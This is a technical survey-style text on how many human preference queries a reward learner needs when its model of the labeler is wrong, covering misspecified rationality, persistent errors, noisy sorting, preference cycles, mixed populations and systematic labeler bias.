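If one labeler answers all the comparisons, assuming the wrong rationality doesn't change the order of the options, and the learner still picks the best one. This holds even after only a few answers, as long as the learner simply maximises the likelihood and sets no limit on the size of rewards.

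The error in β matters once the learner maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by τ, for departing from the reference policy. The best policy then multiplies the reference policy's odds of one response over another by exp(g/τ), where g is the difference in their rewards. With τ = 0.5 and g = 1, that factor is 7.4. A learner that assumes half the true β estimates g as 2 and uses a factor of 55.

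### Pooling labelers of unequal rationality

Now suppose a careful labeler with β = 4 compares option A with option B, and a careless labeler with β = 0.5 compares B with C. The learner pools unlimited answers from both and fits rewards assuming β = 1 for both labelers.

| Question | Labeler's β | True gap | First option wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 4 | +0.5 | 88% | +2 |
| B or C | 0.5 | −1 | 38% | −0.5 |
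| A or C (never asked) | | −0.5 | | +1.5 |

The learner concludes that A is better than C by 1.5, although C is better than A by 0.5. The careful labeler's consistency makes a small gap look large, and the careless labeler's errors make a large gap look small. Assuming a different shared value of β would not correct the ranking, because it would only divide the 1.5 by that value.

After about 24 answers to each question, a 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and C contains only values that favor A, and more answers narrow it around 1.5. A theorem that assumes a common β therefore gives the number of queries the learner needs to get close to the wrong reward. Testing the fitted model on new answers to the same two questions would not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts both win rates exactly. The learner could find the mistake by asking the careful labeler to compare A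 with C, and by the majority-vote bound, seven answers give the right order with 95% confidence.

Having each labeler provide half of the answers on each pair also helps. The fitted gap between A and C is then −0.45, close to the true −0.5, because both questions get the same mix of labelers and the combined win rate still rises with the gap. But that win rate doesn't follow a logistic curve, so estimates from longer chains of comparisons can still be wrong. All of this assumes that the labelers share one reward function.

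The same distortion can arise when one person gives two kinds of feedback. Someone may steer a robot clumsily but judge recordings of it well, so their demonstrations have a lower β than their comparisons. A learner that uses one β for both will exaggerate the gaps it learns from comparisons relative to those from demonstrations.

### When to stop and what to ask

A wrong β can also mislead a learner that asks one labeler a single question. The early-stopping procedure CheckBit ends once the odds in favour of one answer reach (1−δ)/δ. Each answer should change the logarithm of the odds by βg, but a learner that assumes β̂ changes it by β̂g. When it stops, the true odds are

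((1−δ)/δ)^(β/β̂).

The table gives the consequences for a near tie and δ = 0.05, ignoring the rounding to whole answers.

| Assumed β | Actual chance of a wrong conclusion | Answers used, relative to the correct β |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 0.3% | 2.2 |
| Correct | 5% | 1 |
| Twice the true value | 19% | 0.35 |
| Four times the true value | 32% | 0.10 |

An underestimate wastes queries, while an overestimate breaks the guarantee and makes the learner look efficient.

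The assumed β also determines how informative the learner expects an answer to be. When two options differ greatly in value but each is equally likely to be the better one, an answer from a labeler who is right 95% of the time provides 0.71 bits of information. If the labeler's β is actually a quarter of what the learner assumes, the labeler is right only 68% of the time and the answer provides 0.09 bits. When the learner can choose between labelers or kinds of feedback, such errors can lead it to choose the wrong source.

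### Overestimates and underestimates in experiments

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests wrong values of β in a simulated 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, where the reward assigns a value to each of four colours. A simulated person gives demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, or emergency stops, which halt the agent at a chosen point on its planned route. The learner infers the reward from five pieces of feedback, using the true β, a β fitted beforehand to calibration answers, or β = 1.

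When the person was much noisier than the default of β = 1 implies, using the default led to far higher regret than using a fitted value, which did about as well as the true value. The default did little harm when the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies.

A wrong β matters here even with one kind of feedback, because the experiment fixes the overall size of the four colour values, so the learned reward cannot be rescaled to compensate. Suppose a learner must determine whether the gap in value between two options is 1 or 0, and the true gap is 1. With an assumed β of 10, each right answer multiplies the odds of a gap of 1 by 2, while each wrong answer divides them by 11,000. One mistake cancels 13 right answers, so with a labeler who is right 90% of the time, the learner ends up favouring a gap of 0, meaning that the options are equally good. With an assumed β of 1, the factors are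 1.5 and 1.9, and the same labeler's answers lead to the correct gap.

The paper proves a general version of this. If a choice falls short of the best available reward by L, the likelihood of the true reward given that choice is at most exp(−β̂L). The paper also claims that, with a perfect labeler, the true reward maximises the likelihood for any assumed β. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and a reward function with larger gaps between rewards could fit the answers better. The simulations therefore support the advice to err on the low side better than that proof does.

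In further simulations, the learner also chose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was highly rational, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was less rational, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. This is because a comparison can limit the person to two informative options, while a noisy demonstrator has many uninformative actions to choose from.

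The harm from a wrong β depended on whether the learner used it to choose questions or to interpret the answers, and which use mattered more varied by setting. In one setting, the true β values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1. The correct β mattered most for choosing questions, because the learner needed it to identify comparisons as the reliable source. In another setting, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The learner mostly requested demonstrations whether it used the true values or the default, and the correct β mattered more for interpreting them.

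A user study with seven participants used the same grid. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen. Demonstrating was difficult because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding if the participant pressed nothing. For each reward function, the learner fitted β to the data from the other four. Compared with β = 1, fitting β reduced regret when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the effect was clearest when it could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). Fitting made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The paper's error bars treat the 35 trials as separate observations, although each participant contributed five. If the p-values were calculated the same way, they overstate the certainty of these results.

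### Fitting β to a biased person

A learner can fit β to a person with systematic biases, even though no value of β describes that person exactly. The same paper simulated people who are short-sighted, people who attend only to the most intense moments, and people who overrate the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism.

When a person had both of the first two biases, the default β gave a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is a random one. The fitted β gave 0.11, and an exact model of the biases gave 0.05. For optimists, the best-fitting β changed with the reward function, so a value from the calibration questions did not carry over to other reward functions. Extreme short-sightedness was also a problem because nearly all candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

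*Human irrationality* compares a learner given the person's type of irrationality with one that always models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality did. In one example, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner treats this as evidence that the distant reward is not much larger.

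### When a small modelling error becomes a large reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of the human must be. Their learner sees demonstrations and picks the reward that makes those demonstrations most likely under the assumed model. They measure the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's.

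The first theorem shows that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed model, there is a possible true model arbitrarily close to the assumed one that makes each observed action the person's most likely choice, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest value possible.

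In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner infers from the choice of 1 that the person values high numbers. The person may instead value low numbers but have a quirk that inflates the appeal of a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is 10^(−12) wide, they choose from it less than once in 1,000 times, so the learner's model of the person remains close to the true one, and the misleading demonstration is rare. The researchers call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice.

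Their second theorem gives a condition that excludes such quirks. The log-probability of each choice, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards with a curvature of at least c everywhere. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c)·D_KL,

where D_KL is the average divergence over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the learner's estimate minimises the assumed model's average log loss. At the true reward, this loss exceeds the lowest loss any model could achieve by exactly D_KL. The curvature condition makes the assumed model's loss at a distance x from the estimate at least c·x²/2 higher than at the estimate itself. The squared distance between the estimate and the true reward is therefore at most 2·D_KL/c. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues also impose it on the true one.

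For a Bradley-Terry comparison with β = 1, the curvature is σ′(g), so c is 1/κ and the limit on the squared error becomes 2κ·D_KL. The curvature constant κ, which inflated the query bounds, therefore also magnifies errors in the model. Suppose a labeler follows the Bradley-Terry model but presses the wrong button 1% of the time. When the true gap is 1, the fitted gap is 0.98, but when the true gap is 10, the fitted gap is only 4.6, even though the divergence is just 0.04.

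Hong and colleagues also show that D_KL grows at most linearly with a person's error about the environment or the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. But the constants are large. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and a person who uses a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.98, the upper bound on D_KL is 1,200, which is too high to be useful.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. In three small grids, the learner inferred the value of a goal from people who underestimated the chance of slipping or were too short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it inferred the location of the landing pad. Ten people played a version of the game, and the researchers trained one policy to imitate them. They then moved the assumed model gradually from near-optimal play towards that policy. The reward error fell as the model improved,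 without sudden jumps. But each experiment inferred only a single number, and the gradual blend covers only a few of the ways a model of people can be wrong.

### Labelers with different faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark in which simulated labelers compare short clips of a robot's behaviour.

| Labeler | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
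| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Answers like the oracle, then flips 10% of answers |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |

The myopic labeler puts about two thirds of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The learner fits the same Bradley-Terry model, with β = 1, regardless of which labeler answers. Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE, the stronger algorithm, had a budget of 500 to 2,000 queries for the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm tasks.

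Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal labelers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. The stochastic labeler follows the same model that the learner fits, so the poor results with it suggest that the cause is noise rather than a wrong β. The mistaken labeler also introduces a modelling error, because it is right 90% of the time regardless of the reward gap between the two options. A Bradley-Terry learner with β = 1 would therefore infer a gap of 2.2 for every pair.

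Suppose A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1, and D beats C by 5. If the mistaken labeler compares only these three pairs, the learner concludes that A is better than D by 2.2, although D is better by 4.8. No value of β corrects this ranking, because the labeler's error rate does not depend on the size of the gap. Lee and colleagues tried softening the labels, as if 10% of the answers were random, and found only marginal gains.

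On the task of making a four-legged robot walk, the skipping and equal labelers were more useful than the oracle. This may be because the oracle always prefers the better clip, even when the difference is small, and a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a large gap from this consistency, an estimate that the equal labeler's answer corrects. Choosing the most uncertain queries worked best on this task, even though it produced more "equal" answers than the other methods.

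### Lowering β for suspected bias

A fixed β treats every answer from a labeler as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead assign a separate β to each answer. They target cognitive biases, such as judging it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the labeler's chosen response reflects such a bias. The answer then receives

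β = σ(k·(θ − D)),

where the threshold θ sets how much suspicion is acceptable and k sets how sharply β falls beyond it. A suspicious answer gets a β near zero and hardly affects the reward.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. They simulated the labels, with three biased answers for every correct one, and trained a reward model and then a language model on them. On the larger collection, which had 2,900 test questions, the language model trained with the method answered correctly 67.6% of the time. The original model scored 42.4%, and a model trained with β = 1 scored only 1.8%. Other fixed values of β and random ones did about as badly. With five biased answers for every correct one, the model trained with the method scored 53.5%.

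The failure of every fixed β is what the rescaling argument predicts, since a common β cannot reverse a majority. A separate β for each answer can. Let g be the reward of the correct response minus that of the biased one, and let β_c and β_b be the values assigned to correct and biased answers. With three biased answers for every correct one, the learner minimises

3·log(1 + exp(β_b·g)) + log(1 + exp(−β_c·g)).

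The slope at g = 0 is (3β_b − β_c)/2, so the correct response wins only if β_c is more than three times β_b. At a ratio of five to one, β_c must be more than five times β_b.

The method depends on a judge that can tell biased answers from sound ones. Compared with β = 1, performance improved by over 80 percentage points on all 21 types of bias that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four types it recognised with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues also needed 20 annotated examples per bias to correct judgments that pointed the wrong way. To choose k and θ, they needed a validation set with known correct answers, but many preferences have no correct answer to check against. The experiments involved no human labelers.

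There is also no query bound for this method. Because β depends on the labeler's answer, the probabilities of the two answers do not sum to one. With β_c = 0.9, β_b = 0.1 and g = 2, they are 86% and 45%. The formula weights data, so theorems about Bradley-Terry labelers do not apply to it.

### What calibration costs

Measuring β requires questions for which the reward gap between the options is already known. If only the right answer is known, the questions show how often the labeler is right but do not determine β. In the calibration stage of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, participants were told which reward to pursue, which the paper acknowledges may be difficult outside a laboratory.

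β and g play the same role in the Bradley-Terry formula, so learning β to within 10% takes as many answers as learning a gap to within 10%. That is about 230 if the labeler is right on 92% of the calibration questions, and about 1,700 if they are right on 62%. The simulations used 20 calibration answers for each kind of feedback, four times as many as the five from which the learner then inferred the reward. Twenty comparisons determine β only to within about a third, even with ideal gaps. The paper reports mean errors of about 0.05 to 0.06 in the fitted β, which is small for a β of 1 but large for a β of 0.1.

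Pooling labelers requires less information, because it is enough to know the ratios between their β values, which can be estimated from questions that several labelers answer. If both labelers in the earlier example compare A with B, their log-odds are 2 and 0.25, so one β is eight times the other.

A person's behaviour can also change while the learner is calibrating. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If the learner knows only that their average regret shrinks to zero, it can identify the best action but not the sizes of the rewards. If their choices are Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and their own estimates of the rewards converge fast enough, the learner can recover the sizes from how often they choose each action.

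A learner with only a rough estimate of β can assume a lower value. In the stopping calculation, overestimating β by a third raises the error rate from 5% to about 10%. Assuming two thirds of the true value lowers the error rate to about 1% but requires about 60% more answers.

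## Errors that asking again does not remove

A learner that knows β exactly may still be wrong about what happens when it repeats a question. The majority-vote calculation assumes that a labeler who is right 80% of the time errs independently on each repeat, like a biased coin. The same 80% could also come from a person who has one fixed answer to each question and is wrong on a fifth of them, or from a crowd in which four people out of five hold one opinion and the fifth holds another. The learner can't distinguish these cases from a single answer, but they differ greatly in how much a second answer would tell it.

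### Repeats that share a mistake

Let φ be the correlation between two answers to the same question. It is 0 for fresh errors and 1 for fully persistent ones. If an answer is wrong with probability p, averaged over questions, the share of wrong answers among n repeats has variance

p(1−p)·(1 + (n−1)φ)/n.

If a labeler answers the same question n times and the answers have pairwise correlation φ, their average has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n−1)φ) independent answers, which never exceeds 1/φ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand repeats are worth fewer than ten independent answers. For a labeler who is right 55% of the time, 95% confidence takes about 270 independent answers, so no number of repeats is enough. If this labeler's accuracy varies across questions along a bell curve, the majority answer will be wrong on about 37% of the questions even after many repeats.

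Repeating questions can also make a labeler look more accurate than they are. Suppose someone permanently misreads one question in ten and makes a fresh error one time in nine on the others. Any single answer is right 80% of the time, but a majority vote is still wrong on at least 10% of the questions. Two answers to the same question agree 82% of the time, compared with 68% if all the errors were fresh. A learner that assumes fresh errors and estimates accuracy from this agreement would conclude that the labeler is right 90% of the time.

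Asking several people helps to the extent that they misread different questions. Mistakes that all labelers share are a form of systematic bias.

### Sorting when each pair has only one answer

A learner that can't usefully repeat a question can still ask related ones. Theorists have studied how much this helps when sorting a list.

If errors are independent each time a comparison is repeated, the learner can recover the exact order with high probability. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) assumes such errors and a fixed lower bound above one half on the probability that each answer is right. The obvious method is to run an ordinary sorting procedure, which makes on the order of n·log n comparisons for n items, and replace each comparison with a majority vote. This adds a second logarithmic factor, because each vote must be reliable enough that all of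 them are likely to be right. The paper shows that on the order of n·log(n/δ) comparisons suffice for an error probability of δ, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Finding only the best item avoids the factor log n, as in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. One of Feige and colleagues' methods for this is a knockout tournament in which the labeler compares each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. The number of pairs halves each round, so the total is only about 3n comparisons. With 1,024 items and a labeler who is right 80% of the time, the best item wins the tournament 62% of the time. Making five times as many comparisons of every pair raises this to 94%.

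If the errors are fully persistent, the extra games only repeat the first result. The best item must then win ten rounds that each depend on a single answer, so it wins the tournament 11% of the time, however many games each match has.

*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies sorting when each pair has only one answer, which is right with probability at least 1/2 + Δ, and errors on different pairs are independent. Its examples are a football league, where the result of a match stands, and a panel in which one expert judges each pair. Preference datasets with a single label per pair have the same structure.

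The learner can no longer reliably recover the exact order. Two neighbours in the true order compare the same way with every other item, so only the comparison between them shows which comes first, and the learner has a single noisy answer to it. A list of 1,000 items can be split into 500 pairs of neighbours. If the labeler is right 80% of the time, about 100 of those pairs come out in the wrong order, and the chance of getting all 500 right is below one in 10^48.

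Items further apart are easier to order. Braverman and Mossel choose the order that contradicts the fewest answers. A wrong order that differs from the true one on D pairs can do as well as the true order only if at least half of the D answers are wrong, which has probability at most

exp(−2DΔ²).

This is the majority-vote bound again, with D different questions in place of D repeats. Moving one item by m places changes m pairs, so when m is well above log(n)/Δ², it is unlikely that even one item is misplaced this way. The full proof also covers many items moving together. It shows that the largest displacement is at most on the order of log n and the sum of all displacements at most on the order of n, so the average displacement stays below a constant however long the list is. This takes on the order of n·log n comparisons, the same order as exact sorting when repeating a comparison gives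 a fresh error.

*Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* proves that the largest displacement cannot be smaller than this. The argument in that 2017 paper concerns the first item and the item at position h. Exchanging them changes the correct answers to 2h − 3 questions, so any record of answers is at most ((1−p)/p)^(2h−3) times as probable under one order as under the other. At

h = log n / (2·log((1−p)/p)),

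this ratio is small enough that any method confuses the two items with probability above 1/n. For 1,000 items, h is about 17 if the labeler is right 55% of the time and between 2 and 3 if the labeler is right 80% of the time.

The original algorithm is impractical because its running time grows as n to a power of order 1/Δ⁴. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Penna, 2025) gives the first method that achieves both displacement guarantees in time of order n·log n, provided fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong. Persistent errors therefore limit accuracy, but in this range they don't make the computation harder.

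The learner needs to choose its comparisons well. For random pairs, *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) guarantees that after N comparisons no item is more than about (n²/N)·log n places from its true position, up to a factor of log log n. Reducing this bound to the order of log n takes about n² comparisons. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants, that is a million comparisons, compared with about 7,000 for a learner that chooses its pairs.

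All of these sorting results assume a minimum margin, even between neighbours. Shah and Wainwright (2018), who study how to find the k best items from pairwise comparisons, warn that results that assume one error probability for all pairs can fail. Neighbours in a long list of real options are usually nearly tied, so sorting with a Bradley-Terry labeler would misplace items by more positions than the theorems allow. Each misplacement would reduce the reward only slightly.

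For reward learning, persistent errors need not raise the query count much. If d features determine the reward and the errors on different pairs are independent, a learner that asks about each pair only once does as well as it would with fresh errors. The bounds fail for learners that repeat questions. CheckBit only repeats questions, and Kong and Yang's greedy list can include one state-action pair many times, because the models may still differ on it after a single entry. The errors must also be independent between *similar* questions. Someone who misreads a clip of a falling robot will probably misread a nearly identical clip too, so the second question adds little more information than a repeat would.

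### Answers that no available rule explains

Sorting theorems assume that the items have a true order, even though the labeler makes errors. Agnostic learning drops this assumption too. The labeler's answers may follow any pattern, and the learner predicts them with a rule from a given class. If the best rule in the class has error rate ν, the learner must find a rule with an error rate of at most ν + ε, without knowing whether ν comes from random mistakes or from a pattern that no rule in the class can express.

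For some problems, every learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels, even if it can choose its questions. Here ν is the best rule's error rate and ε is the excess error allowed. Suppose a robot meets one kind of situation in 20% of its decisions. In that situation, the labeler calls a certain action good either 55% or 45% of the time, and the learner doesn't know which. Everywhere else, the learner already knows the right answer and the labeler is always right. The best rule has an error rate of 20% × 45% = 9%, and the rule that guesses the other way has an error rate of 11%. To guarantee an error rate less than two percentage points above the best, the learner must find out which way the labeler leans. Because the labeler is only five percentage points from an even split, that takes at least about 80 answers on average for 95% confidence.

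If the labeler's probabilities are 51% and 49%, guessing wrong adds only 0.4 percentage points of error, but avoiding the wrong guess takes at least about 2,000 answers. Making the permitted error five times smaller here makes the number of answers needed 25 times larger.

In general, let the doubtful situation make up a share 2ν of all decisions, with margin Δ. The best rule's error rate is then close to ν, and a wrong guess adds 4νΔ. Setting this equal to ε gives Δ = ε/(4ν), and since one question takes on the order of 1/Δ² answers, the learner needs on the order of ν²/ε². If the share 2ν consists of d situations that reveal nothing about one another, the learner must settle most of them separately, which takes on the order of

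d·ν²/ε²

labels.

In this example, a passive learner, which receives labels for randomly drawn situations, needs five times as many labels because only a fifth of them concern the doubtful situation. That is 400 labels in the first case and 10,000 in the second. For decades theorists could prove a saving of this kind only for some classes of rules. Their bounds also contained the disagreement coefficient, which measures how large a share of situations the remaining good rules still disagree about. When it was large, the bounds did not guarantee any improvement. Even under bounded noise, the condition Hanneke and Yang give for an improvement is that the star number be well below 2Δ·d/ε, and intervals never satisfy this condition.

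*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes the disagreement coefficient from the main term of the bound. For every class of rules, this term is smaller than the corresponding term for passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. When ν is much larger than ε, passive learning takes on the order of d·ν/ε² labels, and choosing questions reduces this to d·ν²/ε², in line with the example.

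The theorem makes active querying worthwhile in more cases, but the reduction in labels is modest when the answers are hard to predict. Ignoring constants, the reduction is a factor of 10 at ν = 10% and only 2.5 at ν = 40%. The main term also still grows as 1/ε², so with ν fixed at 10% and d = 10, reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 1,000 labels to 100,000.

When ν is about as small as ε, the factor ν²/ε² is only a constant, and the remaining queries go toward searching among the rules. An example in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) then needs only about log(1/ε) queries. Classes such as intervals still need on the order of 1/ε, so Hanneke's reduction of the main term does not always determine the total.

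### Cycles

Even a careful labeler can have preferences that run in a cycle, which no reward function can represent. Suppose someone who judges clips of a walking robot prefers the steadier clip unless the other is much faster. Clip A is slow and very steady, B is average in both respects, and C is fast and shaky. The labeler picks A over B and B over C because the steadier clip is only a little slower, but picks C over A because C is much faster, and gives the same three answers when asked again.

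A cycle can also come from labelers who each have a consistent order. If one third of the labelers rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

If each answer comes from a new randomly chosen labeler, the errors in this example are fresh, and every question has a margin of 1/6. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 54 answers per question for 95% confidence. But the three majorities don't identify a best option, because realizability fails and any single order contradicts at least one of them. The best order mispredicts 44% of answers to randomly drawn questions, while a rule that doesn't have to follow an order could mispredict only 33%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers to the three questions gives all the options the same reward, so it predicts a 50% chance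 of either answer to each question.

However, a reward may still exist even if a person's answers form a cycle. In *Sorting and selection with imprecise comparisons*, Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues assume that a person compares two items correctly if their values differ by at least a fixed threshold, and answers unpredictably if they are closer. Let the threshold be 1, and let three items have values of 0, 0.9 and 1.8. The person may prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, although they always prefer the third to the first. The learner can't tell from these answers which item is the worst, so it may choose the first, which is 1.8 below the best.

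With this kind of labeler, ranking items by their number of wins in a complete round robin never reverses two items more than two thresholds apart. Suppose y exceeds x by more than 2 thresholds. Any item that x beats has a value less than x + 1, so it is more than 1 below y, and y beats it too. Since y also beats x, y has more wins. This holds even if the labeler chooses the unpredictable answers to do as much damage as possible and never changes them.

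### What a Bradley-Terry fit makes of a mixed population

Suppose that 60% of the labelers rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C. The learner draws a random labeler for each answer, asks about every pair equally often, and fits one reward function to unlimited data.

| Question | Share who prefer the first | Bradley-Terry fit |
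|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model ranks B first. To see why, take the average log-likelihood of the answers and set its derivative with respect to the reward r(a) of each option a to zero. This gives

Σ P(a beats b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where both sums run over the other options b. The fit therefore reproduces each option's average win rate, even though it may misstate every individual comparison. If one option has a higher reward than another, its sum on the right is also higher, so the fitted rewards put the options in order of average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%.

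The average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) identify the Borda count as the rule ordinary preference learning uses to combine labelers' preferences when it does not observe how the labelers differ.

The order of A and B now depends on C. Without C on the list, the same labelers would put A first. The order also depends on how often the learner asks about each pair. If 80% of the questions compare A with B and the other two pairs get 10% each, the fit ranks A first. So a learner that concentrates on the pair it finds hardest to settle can end up with a different winner from one that picks pairs at random, however many answers both collect.

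A learner that chooses its questions can correct the resulting bias by recording how likely it was to ask each one. The scheme in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* queries each item it receives with a probability that depends on the item and on earlier labels. It then weights the answer by one over that probability, so an answer to a question that had a one-in-ten chance of being asked counts ten times. Someone must still decide what distribution of questions the weighted answers should represent.

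Win rates also leave out how much each labeler cares. If the 40% who rank A last think it is dangerous and the other 60% barely care which option wins, consistent labelers still produce the same table. The comparisons therefore can't show which option has the highest average reward across the population.

### Replacing the best option

A bound for a mixed or cyclic population requires first defining the learner's target. The table gives three possible targets and their values for the two examples.

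| Target | Definition | 60/40 population | Three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Beats every other option by a majority | A | None |
| Borda winner | Has the highest average win rate | B | All three tie |
| Von Neumann winner | A random mix of options that wins at least half the time against any option | A alone | One third each |

The von Neumann winner is an optimal strategy for a game in which two players each name an option and the labeler picks the winner. The minimax theorem guarantees that one always exists. When the labeler's preferences form a cycle, a policy that follows this strategy would deliberately vary its response.

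The two targets require different numbers of queries and give different answers. In the 60/40 population, A's win rate against B is 0.1 above one half, so about 150 direct comparisons establish with 95% confidence that most labelers prefer A. B's average win rate is 0.1 higher than A's, and establishing that it is higher takes about 300 comparisons of each option against randomly chosen opponents. Both conclusions are correct, and further queries cannot decide which option the developer should want.

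A learner can find the Borda winner without a parametric model such as Bradley-Terry. Comparing an option with a random opponent gives an independent draw whose mean is the option's win rate, so the learner can count wins and drop options that fall clearly behind. With n options, ruling out one whose win rate is h below the best takes on the order of log(n/δ)/h² comparisons, and the total is the sum over all options.

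Assuming the Bradley-Terry model often saves few queries here. Suppose no reward gap exceeds 2.4, so labelers choose the worse option at least about 8% of the time. Changing one option's reward enough to move its average win rate by h then changes each of its answer probabilities by at most about 3.3h. Each answer therefore carries information of order h², and the learner still needs on the order of 1/h² answers. The model helps much more when some comparisons are very lopsided, because it lets the learner infer a small difference from a direct comparison of two close options.

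Generalising from features saves the most queries because the learner does not have to ask about every option separately. The assumption that similar options have similar rewards saves many more queries than the logistic curve does.

A developer could require the learned rule to do well for each of k groups separately, instead of combining the population into one ranking. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) reports that the earlier agnostic bound for this problem contains an extra term of order k/ε², and that nobody knew whether it was necessary. With ten groups and ε = 1%, the extra term is on the order of 100,000 labels, while the factor ν²/ε² is only 100 at ν = 10%.

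### Small departures from Bradley-Terry

Let γ be the largest difference between a true answer probability and the one given by the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. Guo (2026) claims in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that any γ above zero raises the number of comparisons needed for n items from the order of n·log n to n²/γ², which grows without limit as γ approaches zero. But labelers who deviate by at most 0.01 are also among those who deviate by at most 0.1, so guaranteeing success with the smaller group can't take more queries than with the larger one.

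The proof in the appendix considers only one near tie, a pair for which the true probability is 1/2 + γ while the model predicts 1/2, and derives a requirement of log n/(4γ²) comparisons. It then equates this with n²/γ² by assuming a smallest reward gap of 1/n, although that gap doesn't appear in the expression. For n = 500, n²/γ² is about 160,000 times log n/(4γ²). The appendix also keeps the ordinary count when γ is below the smallest gap divided by n, which contradicts the claim about any γ above zero.

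If every answer probability is within γ of its value under a Bradley-Terry model, each option's average win rate is also within γ of its value under that model. With all pairs queried equally often and unlimited answers, the learner therefore ranks two options in the same order as the model whenever their average win rates under the model differ by more than 2γ. It may reverse closer pairs, and more answers to the same questions won't correct those reversals.

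## Systematic bias and the limits of more queries

A labeler's answers can follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly and still favour the wrong option. Suppose a language model has written a short and a long response to the same prompt, and a labeler with β = 1 compares them. In world 1, the long response's true reward is 1 higher, and the labeler judges both responses by their true rewards. In world 2, the short response's true reward is 1 higher, but the labeler likes long answers and judges the long response as if its reward were 2 higher than it is.

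| | True gap, long minus short | Added for length | Gap behind the answers | Long response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| World 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 73% |

The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so after any number of queries, a learner chooses the long response with the same probability q in both. Its average loss is 1 − q in world 1 and q in world 2. These add up to 1, so the average loss is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. The query complexity is therefore infinite for any target loss below 1/2.

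Asking the same labeler better questions doesn't correct the bias. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of them length, and the bias adds a constant to the weight of length. The learner can find out how much every other feature matters from comparisons of responses of equal length. But comparisons of responses with different lengths reveal only the sum of length's true weight and the bias, and no choice of pairs separates the two.

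A limit on the bias also limits the loss it can cause. If the answers imply that one option is better by h, and the bias distorts this gap by at most B, the true gap is between h − B and h + B. If h is larger than B, the learner knows which option is better; if h is smaller, choosing the option that looks better can lose up to B − h. Unlimited queries therefore bring the loss per decision down to at most B, but it may stay close to B when the options look nearly tied.

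### Defining the reward as the majority answer

Kong and Yang exclude world 2 by defining what is good as the labeler's majority answer. This is reasonable for some tasks, such as a robot's backflip, where success is largely what people would call a success. The definition also lets a developer check the result by asking the labeler again. But the better of two medical answers is the one that is better for the patient's health, whichever one the labeler prefers.

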